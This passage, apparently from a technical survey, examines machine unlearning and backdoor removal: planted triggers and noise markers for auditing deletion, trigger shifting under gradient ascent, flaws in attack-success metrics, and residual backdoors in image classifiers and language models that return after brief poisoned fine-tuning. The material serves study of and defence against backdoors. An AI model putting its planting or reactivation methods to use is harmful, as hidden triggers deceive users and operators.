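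This last objection matters for what they call a lazy server, which deletes only part of what the user asked for. A small remainder of marked images can keep the trigger working, as in Goel and colleagues' experiments. If the trigger still works almost every time, the user can't tell whether the server deleted none of the marked images or most of them.

Zhou and colleagues instead measure model sensitivity, which needs no planted marker. The tester trains the model a little further on images of one class, adds up the absolute changes in all the weights and divides by the learning rate. A model trained on few dog images has more left to learn from them, so its weights change more. To estimate how many images were removed, the tester trains extra models on 100 dog images, 200 dog images and so on, and records how sensitivity falls as the number grows. If it falls by two units for every extra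 100 images, and the company's model is six units more sensitive to dogs after unlearning than before, the company has probably removed about 300 dog images.

A company could still have removed 300 of someone else's dog images. To catch this, the tester compares sensitivity on the user's images with sensitivity on test images. If the model has not forgotten the user's images, they will change the weights less than the test images do. Across three image datasets, the checks for class and for particular samples were right more than 90% of the time on average, and the estimates of how much data had been removed were off by 4.8% to 8.2%.

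The method requires much more access than Athena does. The tester needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning, plus enough data and computing power to train the extra models, so an individual user with ten queries could not run it. Zhou and colleagues have in mind a data broker with a contractual right to the weights.

### Markers without a trigger

Some planted markers let a tester check for forgetting without a backdoor. Gao and colleagues recommend one that uses the participant's own hard examples. The participant picks the images on which the model's loss is highest, keeps those from the most common class and relabels them with the wrong label that the model most often gives them. The participant then trains on these labels, which lowers the loss, and checks whether the loss rises again after unlearning. On CIFAR-10, full retraining raised the loss from 12.3 to 28.1, and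 the marker also worked when the server used the median.

They call this marker non-invasive because it uses no outside data and no trigger that others could exploit. However, it requires training the shared model on false labels, and it lowered the model's final accuracy by 2.82 points. The backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.53 points but carries a security risk.

Xue and colleagues describe a reversed marker, whose trigger has no effect in the original model and becomes active only after the forget set is gone. A working trigger is therefore the sign of deletion. This answers the objection about defences, since a company that suppressed the trigger would fail the test. However, successful deletion leaves a working backdoor in the model. Their survey also includes WaterDrum, a planted fingerprint for language models that a tester can check from the model's answers alone.

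In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) add a different pattern of random noise $\xi$ to each chosen training image, leave the image's label unchanged and record the pattern. They draw every value in $\xi$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Since no two images share a pattern, the model has no common rule to learn, and nobody can use the noise to control its answers.

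The noise still leaves a trace. In a simple linear model, each training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, and so adds a little of that input's noise as well. To look for the trace, the tester takes the clean original image and computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest. The score is

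$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If the model never trained on $\xi$, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For patterns the model did train on, the researchers found nearly the same distribution, but with a mean above 0. Perfect unlearning would bring the mean back to 0.

If the shift is 0.4, a single image gives only weak evidence. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unused patterns would catch only about 2.7% of the used ones. But 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 750 images, and the average of 750 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.037, so an average of 0.4 would be almost 11 standard errors from zero.

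The researchers marked 1.5% of the data for two models, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model on film reviews. They gave eight unlearning methods the full list of marked examples and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. No method matched retraining in both accuracy and removal of the noise. Most did well on a standard membership inference attack, so an auditor who used only that attack would have accepted them.

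Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried poisons meant to do harm, and found that a method's success depended on the poison. In one case, 750 poisoned images lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model to 81.67%. Ten passes of fine-tuning on the retained data raised it to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% reported for retraining. Such fine-tuning typically failed to remove the noise, and it also failed against a poison that makes the model misclassify particular test images. Gradient ascent reduced both on the image model but not on GPT-2.

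These results seem hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' federated experiment, in which planted labels faded quickly. The results probably differ because those labels conflicted with the remaining data. A noisy cat image labelled "cat" doesn't conflict with that data, so further training puts no particular pressure on the model to forget the noise.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that poison changes a model more than ordinary data do. With a simple classifier on top of fixed image features, removing harmful poison required a larger change in the weights than removing random clean images. In a linear regression, the required change was also nearly perpendicular to the direction in which training on clean data moves the weights. If this holds for deep networks, a method that fails on poison might still do reasonably well on ordinary data, and the title of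 their paper would be too pessimistic about unlearning for privacy requests. They compared the size of the weight changes for the harmful poisons but not for the noise, so it is unclear how far this explains the noise results.

The noise marker is closer to ordinary data than a backdoor is, because each image keeps its label and has its own noise pattern. However, testing for the marker requires access to gradients, which an ordinary user of an online service doesn't have. A slight alignment with the noise shows that the image still influences the model, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the image from the model.

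### A failed test is more informative than a passed one

Defenders of planted triggers can accept most of these objections and still find the test useful. If a trigger still works after the supposed deletion, the usual explanation is that deletion failed. In the ten-query example, five or more successes are about 600 times as likely if the company kept the data as if it deleted them. Four or fewer successes are about 160 times as likely if the company deleted the data as if it kept them and left the trigger alone. But they are no more likely if it deleted the data than if it kept them and removed the trigger.

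Suppose that, before testing, a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the company deleted the data, a 20% chance that it did nothing, and a 10% chance that it kept the data but removed the trigger. If the model passes, the chance of deletion rises to about 87%, and if it fails, the chance drops to about 0.6%. With a thousand queries, a fail would lower the chance further, but a pass could never raise it above 87.5%, because the company might still have removed only the trigger.

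A trigger can keep working even after a company removes the images a user listed for deletion. Another user may have chosen a similar trigger, which is why Sommer and colleagues suggest that each user plant several and go by the one with the lowest success rate. Marked images may also remain in the training data under another name, for example because someone else uploaded copies. Retraining without the listed images would then fulfill the user's request, but the trigger would survive, just as undiscovered poison restored it in Schoepf and Foster's retraining experiments.

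The asymmetry matters less when nobody is trying to cheat. Sommer and colleagues propose that companies test themselves with planted triggers, to find bugs in their deletion software or to measure approximate unlearning methods. In the previous section, a planted trigger exposed a weakness in HF-KCU that membership inference had missed. If the rate had been low, the developers would still have had to check whether the method also worked on unmarked data.

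## Can the trigger still change the answer when attack success rate is low?

The trigger can still change the answer when ASR is low, because ASR counts any answer other than the target label as a failed attack. If a model used to classify a patched 4 as a 9 and now classifies it as a 7, ASR falls, but the patch still causes a mistake.

A low ASR does not show that a model classifies triggered inputs correctly, because an input that avoids the target label can still get a different wrong label. In the MNIST test of *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, ASR averaged about 10% after unlearning, but the model classified only 57.41% of triggered images correctly on average, whereas the retrained models got nearly all of them right. Both the ASR and the accuracy appear to exclude images of 9s, the target class, so the unlearned model must have given about 32% of triggered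 images some other wrong digit.

The patch may not have caused all of these mistakes. The method resets weights and, in this test, didn't repair the model afterwards. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the same kind of reset lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 93.53% to 76.05%. The paper doesn't report this accuracy for MNIST, so general damage to the model could explain much of the 32%. Testing the same images without the patch would separate the two causes.

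### How gradient ascent can move a trigger to another class

*Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how unlearning itself can create such mistakes. In what the paper calls trigger shifting, the trigger no longer produces the target label after gradient ascent but pushes inputs toward a different wrong label.

The cause lies in the loss function that most classifiers use. Let $z_k$ be the model's score, or logit, for class $k$. The model turns these scores into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. On a poisoned example with target label $t$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_t$. Its derivatives are

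$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad (k\neq t).$$

Gradient ascent moves each score in the direction that raises the loss. If a step of size $\eta$ could act on the scores directly, it would change them as follows:

$$z_t\to z_t-\eta(1-p_t),\qquad z_k\to z_k+\eta\,p_k.$$

The target's score falls, and all the other scores rise by the same total amount. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) uses this calculation to explain why lowering the target's probability doesn't remove the model's dependence on the trigger.

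Suppose a model gives a patched 4 a probability of 90% for 9, 6% for 7, 3% for 4 and 1% for the remaining digits together. With $\eta=1$, the score for 9 falls by 0.10, while the score for 7 rises by 0.06 and the score for 4 rises by 0.03, so the wrong digit 7 increases its lead over the correct digit 4. The difference between the scores of any two non-target classes $a$ and $b$ changes by $\eta(p_a-p_b)$, so whichever class is ahead pulls further ahead. The true label doesn't affect these changes, because the poisoned example is labeled 9 and the formula doesn't include what the image originally showed.

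For many images, the true class will be the runner-up, and gradient ascent will then push the model toward the correct answer. But in a real network, gradient ascent changes weights, not individual scores, and all triggered images share the weights that respond to the patch. If 7 is the runner-up for most of the poisoned images, those weights may come to link the patch with 7, which would also affect patched 4s. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a competition between the remaining classes, which one class eventually wins.

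Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker adds a trigger to some negative reviews and relabels them as positive. With two classes, gradient ascent on these examples can only push the model's predictions for them toward "negative". This is the correct answer for every review in the forget set, so the backdoor appears to be gone. However, the model may also learn that the trigger itself means "negative", and will then misclassify positive reviews that contain it. Training on clean reviews at the same time doesn't prevent this, because none of them contains the trigger.

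Relabelling the triggered reviews as negative and training on them in the ordinary way would push the scores in the same direction as gradient ascent, but the strength of the push would change differently. In ordinary training, the push is proportional to $1-p_{\text{neg}}$, so it starts near full strength and fades as the model learns to answer "negative". In gradient ascent, it is proportional to $p_{\text{neg}}$, so it grows from a hundredth of its full strength when the model gives "negative" a probability of 1% to almost full strength at 99%. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest when the model already answers "negative" and, as Zhao and colleagues note, has no natural stopping point.

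Their own method, robust gradient ascent, adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and a term that keeps the weights from drifting too far. It still works by raising the loss on poisoned examples, so it reduces the cause of trigger shifting but doesn't remove it.

Gradient ascent can work well if the operator stops it in time. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With examples containing the real trigger, gradient ascent removed even a backdoor designed to resist removal, but it became unstable with further training. When the researchers had only an estimated trigger, it often overshot and substantially reduced the model's clean accuracy. The operator can't detect an overshoot from ASR, because ASR is already near its minimum.

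### Why a two-class test needs triggered inputs from both classes

Triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that still get their true label, can detect a shifted trigger. Its reference is again the retrained model, so Chapagain and colleagues report the gap between the two:

$$\text{gap}=\left|\text{triggered accuracy}_{\text{retrained}}-\text{triggered accuracy}_{\text{unlearned}}\right|.$$

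A tester might reasonably compute triggered accuracy on the same inputs as ASR, which exclude the target class. This works with ten classes, because a patched 4 that the model now labels 7 lowers triggered accuracy without raising ASR. With two classes, however, triggered accuracy on these inputs adds nothing. A triggered negative review can only be labeled "positive", which is the target, or "negative", which is correct, so triggered accuracy is exactly $1-\mathrm{ASR}$. A model that labels every triggered review "negative" would score 0% ASR and 100% triggered accuracy, even though it mislabels every triggered positive review.

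The mistakes appear only on triggered positive reviews, which ASR leaves out. Zhao and colleagues therefore insert the trigger into test inputs of all classes. If $\pi$ is the target class's share of the test set and $h$ is the share of triggered target-class inputs that the model gets right, then for two classes

$$\text{triggered accuracy}=\pi h+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

The formula also shows that even a fully backdoored model has a triggered accuracy well above zero. It labels every triggered input as the target class, so it is right on the inputs that belong to that class. Its accuracy is about 50% with two equally common classes and about 25% with four. With two classes, a rise from 50% to 75% is therefore half of the possible improvement.

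### A lower attack success rate with a larger remaining effect

Chapagain and colleagues' method, TICU, trains the model to respond in the same way to a clean text and a copy with the trigger added. They designed it this way to avoid pushing inputs away from any label. The loss penalises differences between the two versions' output probabilities and between their internal representations. It also includes ordinary training on the clean texts, which keeps the shared answer correct, and a term that limits how far the weights move from their original values.

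The tests used five language models as classifiers: BERT, DistilBERT, and versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 with about seven billion parameters. The tasks were to judge film reviews (SST-2), recognise hate speech in social media posts (HSOL) and sort news articles into four topics (AG News). The triggers were a rare word, a fixed phrase, and HiddenKiller, which rewrites a sentence into an unusual grammatical structure. Each of the 45 combinations of model, task and trigger was run with three random seeds. The attacker put triggers in 10% of the training texts outside the target class.

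In each of the 45 combinations, TICU was compared with the strongest of three other methods: gradient ascent, robust gradient ascent, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the planted answers as behaviour to avoid. TICU had the smaller gap in triggered accuracy in 30 combinations, but the better label flip rate, which here is the same as ASR, in only 17. Which method did better depended on the measure in 23 combinations, just over half.

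The table shows three of these cases on film reviews. The last column is calculated from the formula above, given that 49.92% of the test reviews are positive, and doesn't come from the paper.

| Model and trigger | Method | ASR | Triggered accuracy | Triggered accuracy after retraining | Triggered positive reviews still correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2, HiddenKiller | NPO | 5.96% | 66.89% | 78.99% | 40% |
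| LLaMA-2, HiddenKiller | TICU | 19.96% | 79.35% | 78.99% | 79% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | Robust gradient ascent | 3.61% | 84.85% | 89.40% | 73% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | TICU | 11.51% | 90.44% | 89.40% | 92% |
| Qwen2, fixed phrase | Robust gradient ascent | 3.25% | 91.39% | 94.01% | 86% |
| Qwen2, fixed phrase | TICU | 6.36% | 93.74% | 94.01% | 94% |

In each pair, the method with the lower ASR gets more triggered positive reviews wrong. The difference is largest for LLaMA-2. By ASR, NPO did more than three times as well as TICU, but its triggered accuracy was 12.10 points from the retrained model's, compared with 0.36 points for TICU. NPO's model classified 96.66% of clean reviews correctly but only about 40% of positive reviews with the trigger, so general damage can't explain these errors. The trigger, which used to push reviews toward "positive", now pushes many of them toward "negative".

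Some of these mistakes would happen without any backdoor. Rewriting a review into an odd sentence structure makes it harder to classify, and even the retrained LLaMA-2 got about a fifth of the rewritten reviews wrong. If its errors were split evenly between positive and negative reviews, its own ASR would be about 21%. TICU's 19.96% would then be close to the rate expected without a backdoor, rather than a sign of partial failure, and NPO's 5.96% would be far too low. The paper doesn't report the retrained model's ASR, which would have shown whether this estimate is right.

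NPO's gap also varied widely, averaging 12.10 points with a standard deviation of 14.02 over three seeds. A gap can't be negative, so if the researchers computed it separately for each seed, one run must have ended about 28 to 32 points from the retrained model, while the other two averaged less than five. In the bad run, the model classified only about half of the triggered reviews correctly. Its ASR can't have been much above 9%, given the reported average and spread, so nearly all its correct answers must have been on negative reviews, and it must have labelled at least about nine in ten triggered positive reviews as negative.

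NPO did fairly well in two runs and shifted the trigger almost completely in one. A researcher who ran it once and measured only ASR would have reported a success either way. The difference between 12.10 and 0.36 also comes largely from that single run. Running more seeds would show how often such a shift happens.

### What triggered accuracy leaves out

The formula is useful for checking published results. For DistilBERT on HSOL with a fixed phrase, Chapagain and colleagues report an ASR of 60.30% after TICU and a triggered accuracy of 95.29%. These can't both be right, because the two classes are almost equally common, and a model that gets 60.30% of one class wrong can be right at most about 70% of the time overall. The figures would be consistent if the decimal point was misplaced and the intended ASR was 6.03%.

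In other results, a high ASR can overstate how much of the backdoor remains. BERT on HSOL with HiddenKiller had an ASR of 47.55% after TICU, but its triggered accuracy was 74.65%, nearly the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. The retrained model was never trained on the trigger, so HiddenKiller's rewriting of the text probably causes most of these mistakes by itself. Mistral on AG News with the same trigger, however, remained badly compromised. After TICU, its ASR was 69.07% and its triggered accuracy was 46.80%, compared with 78.50% after retraining. No other method did better.

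However, the trigger can still affect predictions when the gap is small, because errors in the two classes can offset each other. Suppose the classes are equally common and the retrained model gets 80% of triggered positive and 80% of triggered negative reviews right. An unlearned model that gets 60% of the positive reviews and 100% of the negative ones right also has a triggered accuracy of 80%. Both the gap and ASR are zero, but the unlearned model misclassifies twice as many triggered positive reviews as the retrained model does. Reporting triggered accuracy separately for each class would show this difference. With more than two classes, a full table of true labels against predicted labels would also show which classes the model now assigns to triggered inputs.

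A tester can also measure the effect of the trigger directly, by counting how often adding it changes the model's answer. This is close to what TICU trains the model to avoid. Its loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If $p$ and $q$ are the output probabilities without and with the trigger, and their divergence is at most $\epsilon$, then

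$$\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|\leq\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.02$, adding the trigger can move at most 10 percentage points of probability between labels. This can change the answer only if the leading label was less than 20 points ahead of the next. The limit applies to gains by any label, so it rules out a shifted trigger as well as the original attack.

The guarantee holds only for inputs and triggers on which the divergence is that small. Chapagain and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't prove unlearning, since training reduces the divergence only on the available examples. TICU also has to find the trigger first. It groups the training texts by their internal representations, treats small, tight clusters as suspected poison and extracts the words or sentence structure they share. The researchers didn't measure how accurate this detection was or repeat the experiment with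 the true trigger, so they can't tell whether the remaining failures come from the detection or the training.

In tests that removed different parts of TICU's loss, the largest increases in ASR came from removing the term that keeps the weights near their backdoored values. For Qwen2 on AG News with a rare word as the trigger, ASR rose from 9.33% to 40.93%. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to lose the backdoor more easily when its weights can move more freely. The researchers take the result as evidence that the term stabilises unlearning, but they don't test why.

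### A correction that gives every flagged image the same label

Trigger shifting isn't limited to methods that train the model. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, studies defences that leave all the weights unchanged and edit the model's internal representation of each input just before the final layer. He derives a simple condition for when such an edit stops a triggered input from getting the target label. Let $m$ be the target's score minus the highest other score, $\delta_t$ the amount by which the edit lowers the target's score, and $\delta_o$ the amount by which it raises the highest score among the other classes. The input leaves the target class when

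$$m<\delta_t+\delta_o.$$

Suppose a patched image of a 4 scores 9 points higher for class 9 than for the next highest class. An edit that lowers the class 9 score by 6 points and raises the best alternative by 2 doesn't change the prediction, because it closes only 8 points of the gap. If the alternative rises by 4 points instead, the edit closes the whole gap and the prediction is no longer 9. This condition is the same whether the new label is 4 or 7, so it describes success as ASR measures it.

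Yu used this to explain why a popular kind of edit often fails. The edit finds the main direction in which the trigger moves the representation and removes that component. Yu supplied matching clean and triggered images, but the edit still worked mainly for a visible patch. On CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 68.3% for a trigger that slightly warps the image, 88.8% for one that blends in a second picture and 94.1% for one that adds a faint wave pattern. For these triggers, the edit changed the scores in the intended direction, but not by enough to overcome the target's lead.

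His own method, InstantForget, first measures how unusual an input's representation is compared with those of clean images. If $h$ is the representation and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean ones, the measure is $(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. When it exceeds a threshold, the method replaces $h$ with

$$(1-\beta)h+\beta M_n,$$

where $M_n$ is the average representation of clean images outside the target class. Across four triggers on CIFAR-10, this reduced ASR to an average of 7.1%.

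The main experiments set $\beta$ to 1, so the formula replaces $h$ entirely with $M_n$. The final layer then receives the same numbers for every flagged image and gives them all the same label. With nine equally common classes outside the target, that label is correct for at most about one flagged image in nine, so the method blocks the attacker's chosen label but usually doesn't recover the correct one.

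That is good enough for some uses, such as a camera system that treats the flag as an alarm and ignores the label. But if the system acts on the label, the trigger still controls it. Someone who knows about the defence can add the trigger to any image and predict the model's answer, so the method itself causes trigger shifting. The defence can also harm results on clean images, because Yu set the threshold to flag about 10% of them. A smaller $\beta$ would keep part of the original representation, and perhaps some information about the true class, but also part of the trigger's effect.

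### Scoring a model that writes text

A classifier has only a limited number of wrong labels to give a triggered input, but a language model that writes free text can replace the planted answer with countless others, including some that mean the same thing. Many tests of such models use exact-match scoring. The attacker trains the model to give one fixed sentence whenever the trigger appears, and the tester counts the answers that contain that sentence. This method is easy to apply and requires no judgement, but it counts an attack as failed if a single word of the sentence changes, even when the meaning stays the same.

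In 2026, a researcher measured how much difference this makes, training two chat models of about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on both ordinary and poisoned instructions. The trigger was a line giving the current year as 2024, and the planted answer was a fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The researcher then applied two published techniques for removing backdoors and tested each on 256 triggered instructions that were not in the training data.

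Ablation looks for attention heads that contribute to the planted answer and sets their output to zero. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Removing 32 heads from Llama-2 changed the wording of some refusals but left the backdoor almost intact. The model still gave the exact refusal in 167 of 256 cases (65.23%), which on its own would suggest that ablation had worked in about a third of them. But another 58 answers contained some version of "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry", which brings the total to 88%. Counting every other kind of refusal brings it to about 99%.

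The other technique, a form of steering, averages the activity of the heads most involved in the backdoor, sums the averages into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts that vector from the model's activations at one layer. At layer 20 of Llama-2, this reduced the exact-match rate to below 5%, and 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

Counting all refusals would fix this problem but not the more general one. A model can also stop refusing and write something false, irrelevant or garbled. And a broad count of refusals has an error of its own, since a healthy model should refuse some requests. The researcher therefore sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

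$$\text{behavioural attack success rate}=1-\frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger}}{\text{share of good answers expected without it}}.$$

These small models often answer badly even without a trigger, and the denominator adjusts for this. The behavioural attack success rate is 0% if the trigger makes no difference and 100% if the model never gives a good answer when the trigger is present.

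| Model | Good answers after steering | Good answers expected | Behavioural attack success rate, before and after | Fall | Fall in exact-match ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 30.47% | 65.63% | 100% to 53.6% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.70% | 73.83% | 99.5% to 72.0% | 28% | 75% |

The calculation is correct. For Llama-2, $30.47/65.63$ is 0.464, which leaves a behavioural attack success rate of 53.6%. Steering undid less than half of the backdoor's effect on the model's answers, although it appeared to remove nearly all of the backdoor when measured by exact matching.

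The comparison for Llama-2 overstates how well steering works, because its two figures come from different layers. The fall of 95% comes from layer 20, where exact matching gives the best result. The 30.47% can't also come from layer 20, because the researcher found about ten times as many good answers at layer 11, and ten times 30.47% is more than 100%. Layer 20 must have given about 3% good answers. The behavioural attack success rate there would be around 95%, so a technique that appears to remove 95% of the backdoor removes only about 5% of it. An operator who used exact matching to choose the layer would pick one of the worst layers for getting useful answers.

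These results come from one planted refusal, two small models and one experimenter. With 256 inputs, sampling error alone could move the behavioural attack success rate for Llama-2 by up to about ten points either way. Neither technique unlearns by training, so we can't infer from these figures how often gradient ascent or fine-tuning would leave a reworded refusal behind. But exact matching would miss a reworded refusal in those cases too, because it checks only the output text.

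### Errors by the judge

Sorting thousands of answers by hand takes a long time, so the researcher had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, do it. To check this judge, the researcher also labelled 280 answers by hand and found 24 disagreements. After reviewing them, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and the hand label in 11, which gives an accuracy of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the researcher.

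Both figures are probably somewhat too high. The researcher re-examined only the disagreements, so any answer that the researcher and the judge both labelled wrongly counts as correct. The same researcher also settled the disagreements after reading the judge's reasoning. Several people labelling the answers independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, would be a stronger check.

To estimate how much such errors matter, suppose the judge accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of the rest. If $g$ is the true share of good answers, the share it accepts is $0.95g+0.05(1-g)$. Solving for $g$ changes Llama-2's 30.47% to 28.3% and the expected 65.63% to 67.4%. The behavioural attack success rate then rises from 53.6% to 58%, which is too small a change to affect the conclusion.

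The same errors matter much more when good answers are rare. If a model gave no good answers, this judge would still report 5%. The roughly 3% at layer 20 is below that, so the actual judge must reject bad answers more reliably than the one in this example, but a difference between 1% and 3% would still be too small to interpret. Errors are also unlikely to be random. A judge that regularly mistakes polite evasions for good answers would inflate the score of any method that produces them, and its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

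Even with a perfect judge, the formula doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from a damaged model. Steering and ablation can make answers worse whether or not the trigger is present, and the researcher found that ablation did. The formula counts this damage as attack success because it compares the edited model's performance on triggered inputs with an undamaged model's expected performance. Suppose a model gives good answers to 66% of instructions before editing. After editing, it does so for 40% of instructions without the trigger and 30% with it. The behavioural attack success rate is $1-30/66$, or about 55%. If the denominator is instead the edited model's own rate without the trigger, the result is $1-30/40$, or 25%. The higher figure measures the total drop in good answers when the trigger is present, while the lower one measures the drop that the trigger still causes in the edited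 model.

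## Is the backdoor gone, or only inactive?

Many models with an ASR near zero still contain part of their backdoor, called a residual backdoor. In experiments since 2024, researchers took models that had gone through a defence or unlearning method and trained them briefly on a few poisoned images. The backdoor often came back almost completely, although the same training had little effect on a model that had never had it.

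### How a low rate can hide a residual backdoor

ASR measures how often the model outputs the target label, but not how close the target label's score is to the highest score when the model outputs something else. In the earlier example of the patched cat, the score for "bird" was 6 points below the highest other score without the patch, and the patch added 15 points, so the model answered "bird". Suppose unlearning cuts the patch's effect to 5 points. The score for "bird" is now 1 point too low, and the model answers "cat". If the same happens with every test image, ASR is zero, as it would be if the patch added nothing.

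However, the backdoor can return much more easily in this model than in a clean one. The patch needs to gain only slightly more than 1 point to work again, compared with more than 6 in a clean model.

A residual backdoor can also remain in a model's early layers without affecting its answers. In an image classifier, the early layers detect features, and the final layer turns those features into a score for each label. If an unlearning method resets only the final layer, the early layers may still respond strongly to the patch, and a little training can reconnect that response to "bird".

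### Comparing the models' internal responses

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) introduces the backdoor existence coefficient to measure such internal responses. It compares the original backdoored model $A$, the treated model $D$ and a clean model $C$.

The researchers first find the neurons in $A$ whose activity changes most when they add the trigger to an image. They then run triggered images through all three models and record the activity of the neurons in those positions. For each layer $l$, they calculate how similar the records from two models are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, is high when images that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. If $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between the treated and backdoored models, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$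 the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, the coefficient over $N$ layers is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the similarity of the backdoored model to itself. The backdoored model therefore scores 1 and the clean model 0. If the clean model's similarity in some layer is 0.40 and the treated model's is 0.85, that layer contributes $0.45/0.60$, or 0.75.

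On CIFAR-10, the researchers applied six methods to models with seven kinds of trigger. Two of them, SAU and FST, lowered average ASR to 2.09% and 2.40%, so by ASR they look about equally good. The paper plots the coefficients without listing values, but describes SAU's as relatively low and FST's as notably high. SAU trains the model on images with small changes designed to mislead it. FST resets the final layer, which may leave the early layers' response to the trigger in place.

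The coefficient could also be high because a treated model starts from the backdoored model's weights, and so may resemble that model in many ways even if nothing of the backdoor remains. If the clean model started from different random weights, its neurons won't correspond by position to those of the backdoored model, and their similarity will be low for reasons unrelated to the trigger. One could check this by calculating the coefficient for neurons that hardly respond to the trigger. If it were just as high for those, it would mostly reflect the models' shared origin.

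The coefficient is also unstable in layers where the clean and backdoored models are very similar. If $S_{C,A}$ is 0.95, a treated model with a similarity of 0.96 scores 0.2, and one with 0.94 scores −0.2.

### Altered triggers and the clean model

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested whether a slightly altered trigger could still produce the target label. In most cases, it worked more often on treated models with a higher coefficient. Because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead almost any classifier, even one without a backdoor, they ran the same test on clean models. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the target label, averaged over the triggers and treatments.

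| Network and dataset | Clean model | Treated models | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 points |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 points |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 points |

Treated models were more vulnerable than clean ones in every case, which supports a residual backdoor. But on average, clean models gave the target label 61.72% of the time and treated models 79.31%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on a backdoor. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a reader who saw only the 93.92% figure would greatly overestimate how much of the backdoor had survived.

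### The retraining test

A more direct test is to train the treated model a little further on poisoned images and see how quickly the backdoor returns. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, did this with CIFAR-10 models whose original training data included about 2,500 poisoned images (5%). After treatment, they trained each model for five passes on about 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the trigger, and measured ASR again on test images. They gave a clean model the same extra training.

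The table shows their results for ResNet-18. The triggers are a patch, faint noise over the whole image, a pattern that differs from image to image, and one that, like Narcissus's, appears only on correctly labelled images of the target class.

| Model | Highest ASR before the test | Patch, after | Noise, after | Varying pattern, after | Correct labels, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.90% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
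| Exact purification | 3.37% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| ANP | 4.24% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 5.77% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FST | 0.81% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 2.64% | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% |
| PAM | 4.92% | 3.90% | 2.69% | 3.31% | 8.31% |

ANP prunes neurons, I-BAU trains on misleading changes to images, and BTI-DBF estimates the trigger and trains against it. ASR was low after treatment with each of these methods, and with FST, but the test brought it back to between 55% and 100%. In the clean model, ASR stayed below 9% under the test.

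Exact purification trains the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and their correct labels, so the defender must know the trigger. It shows that a backdoored model doesn't always relearn its old backdoor quickly after purification. However, as with the patched 4s trained with their correct labels, the purified model hasn't forgotten the backdoor. With the noise trigger, it resisted the extra training even better than the clean model.

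Results varied with the network and the amount of poisoned data. On the larger ResNet-50, the patch trigger's attack success rate returned to only 17.94% after I-BAU, compared with 4.10% in the clean model. When only 1% of the original data were poisoned, the noise trigger's rate reached 0.82% after ANP, below the clean model's 2.77%, so the test showed no residual backdoor in that case.

To find out why the backdoor usually returned so fast, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $w_A$, with those of the treated model, $w_D$:

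$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_A+t\,w_D.$$

At $t=1$ the mixture is the treated model, and lowering $t$ moves it back toward the backdoored one. For most treatments, ASR rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. After exact purification, ASR stayed low until that share passed about 80%. In the patched cat example, most treatments seem to stop soon after the patch has lost enough points to fail, while exact purification removes many more.

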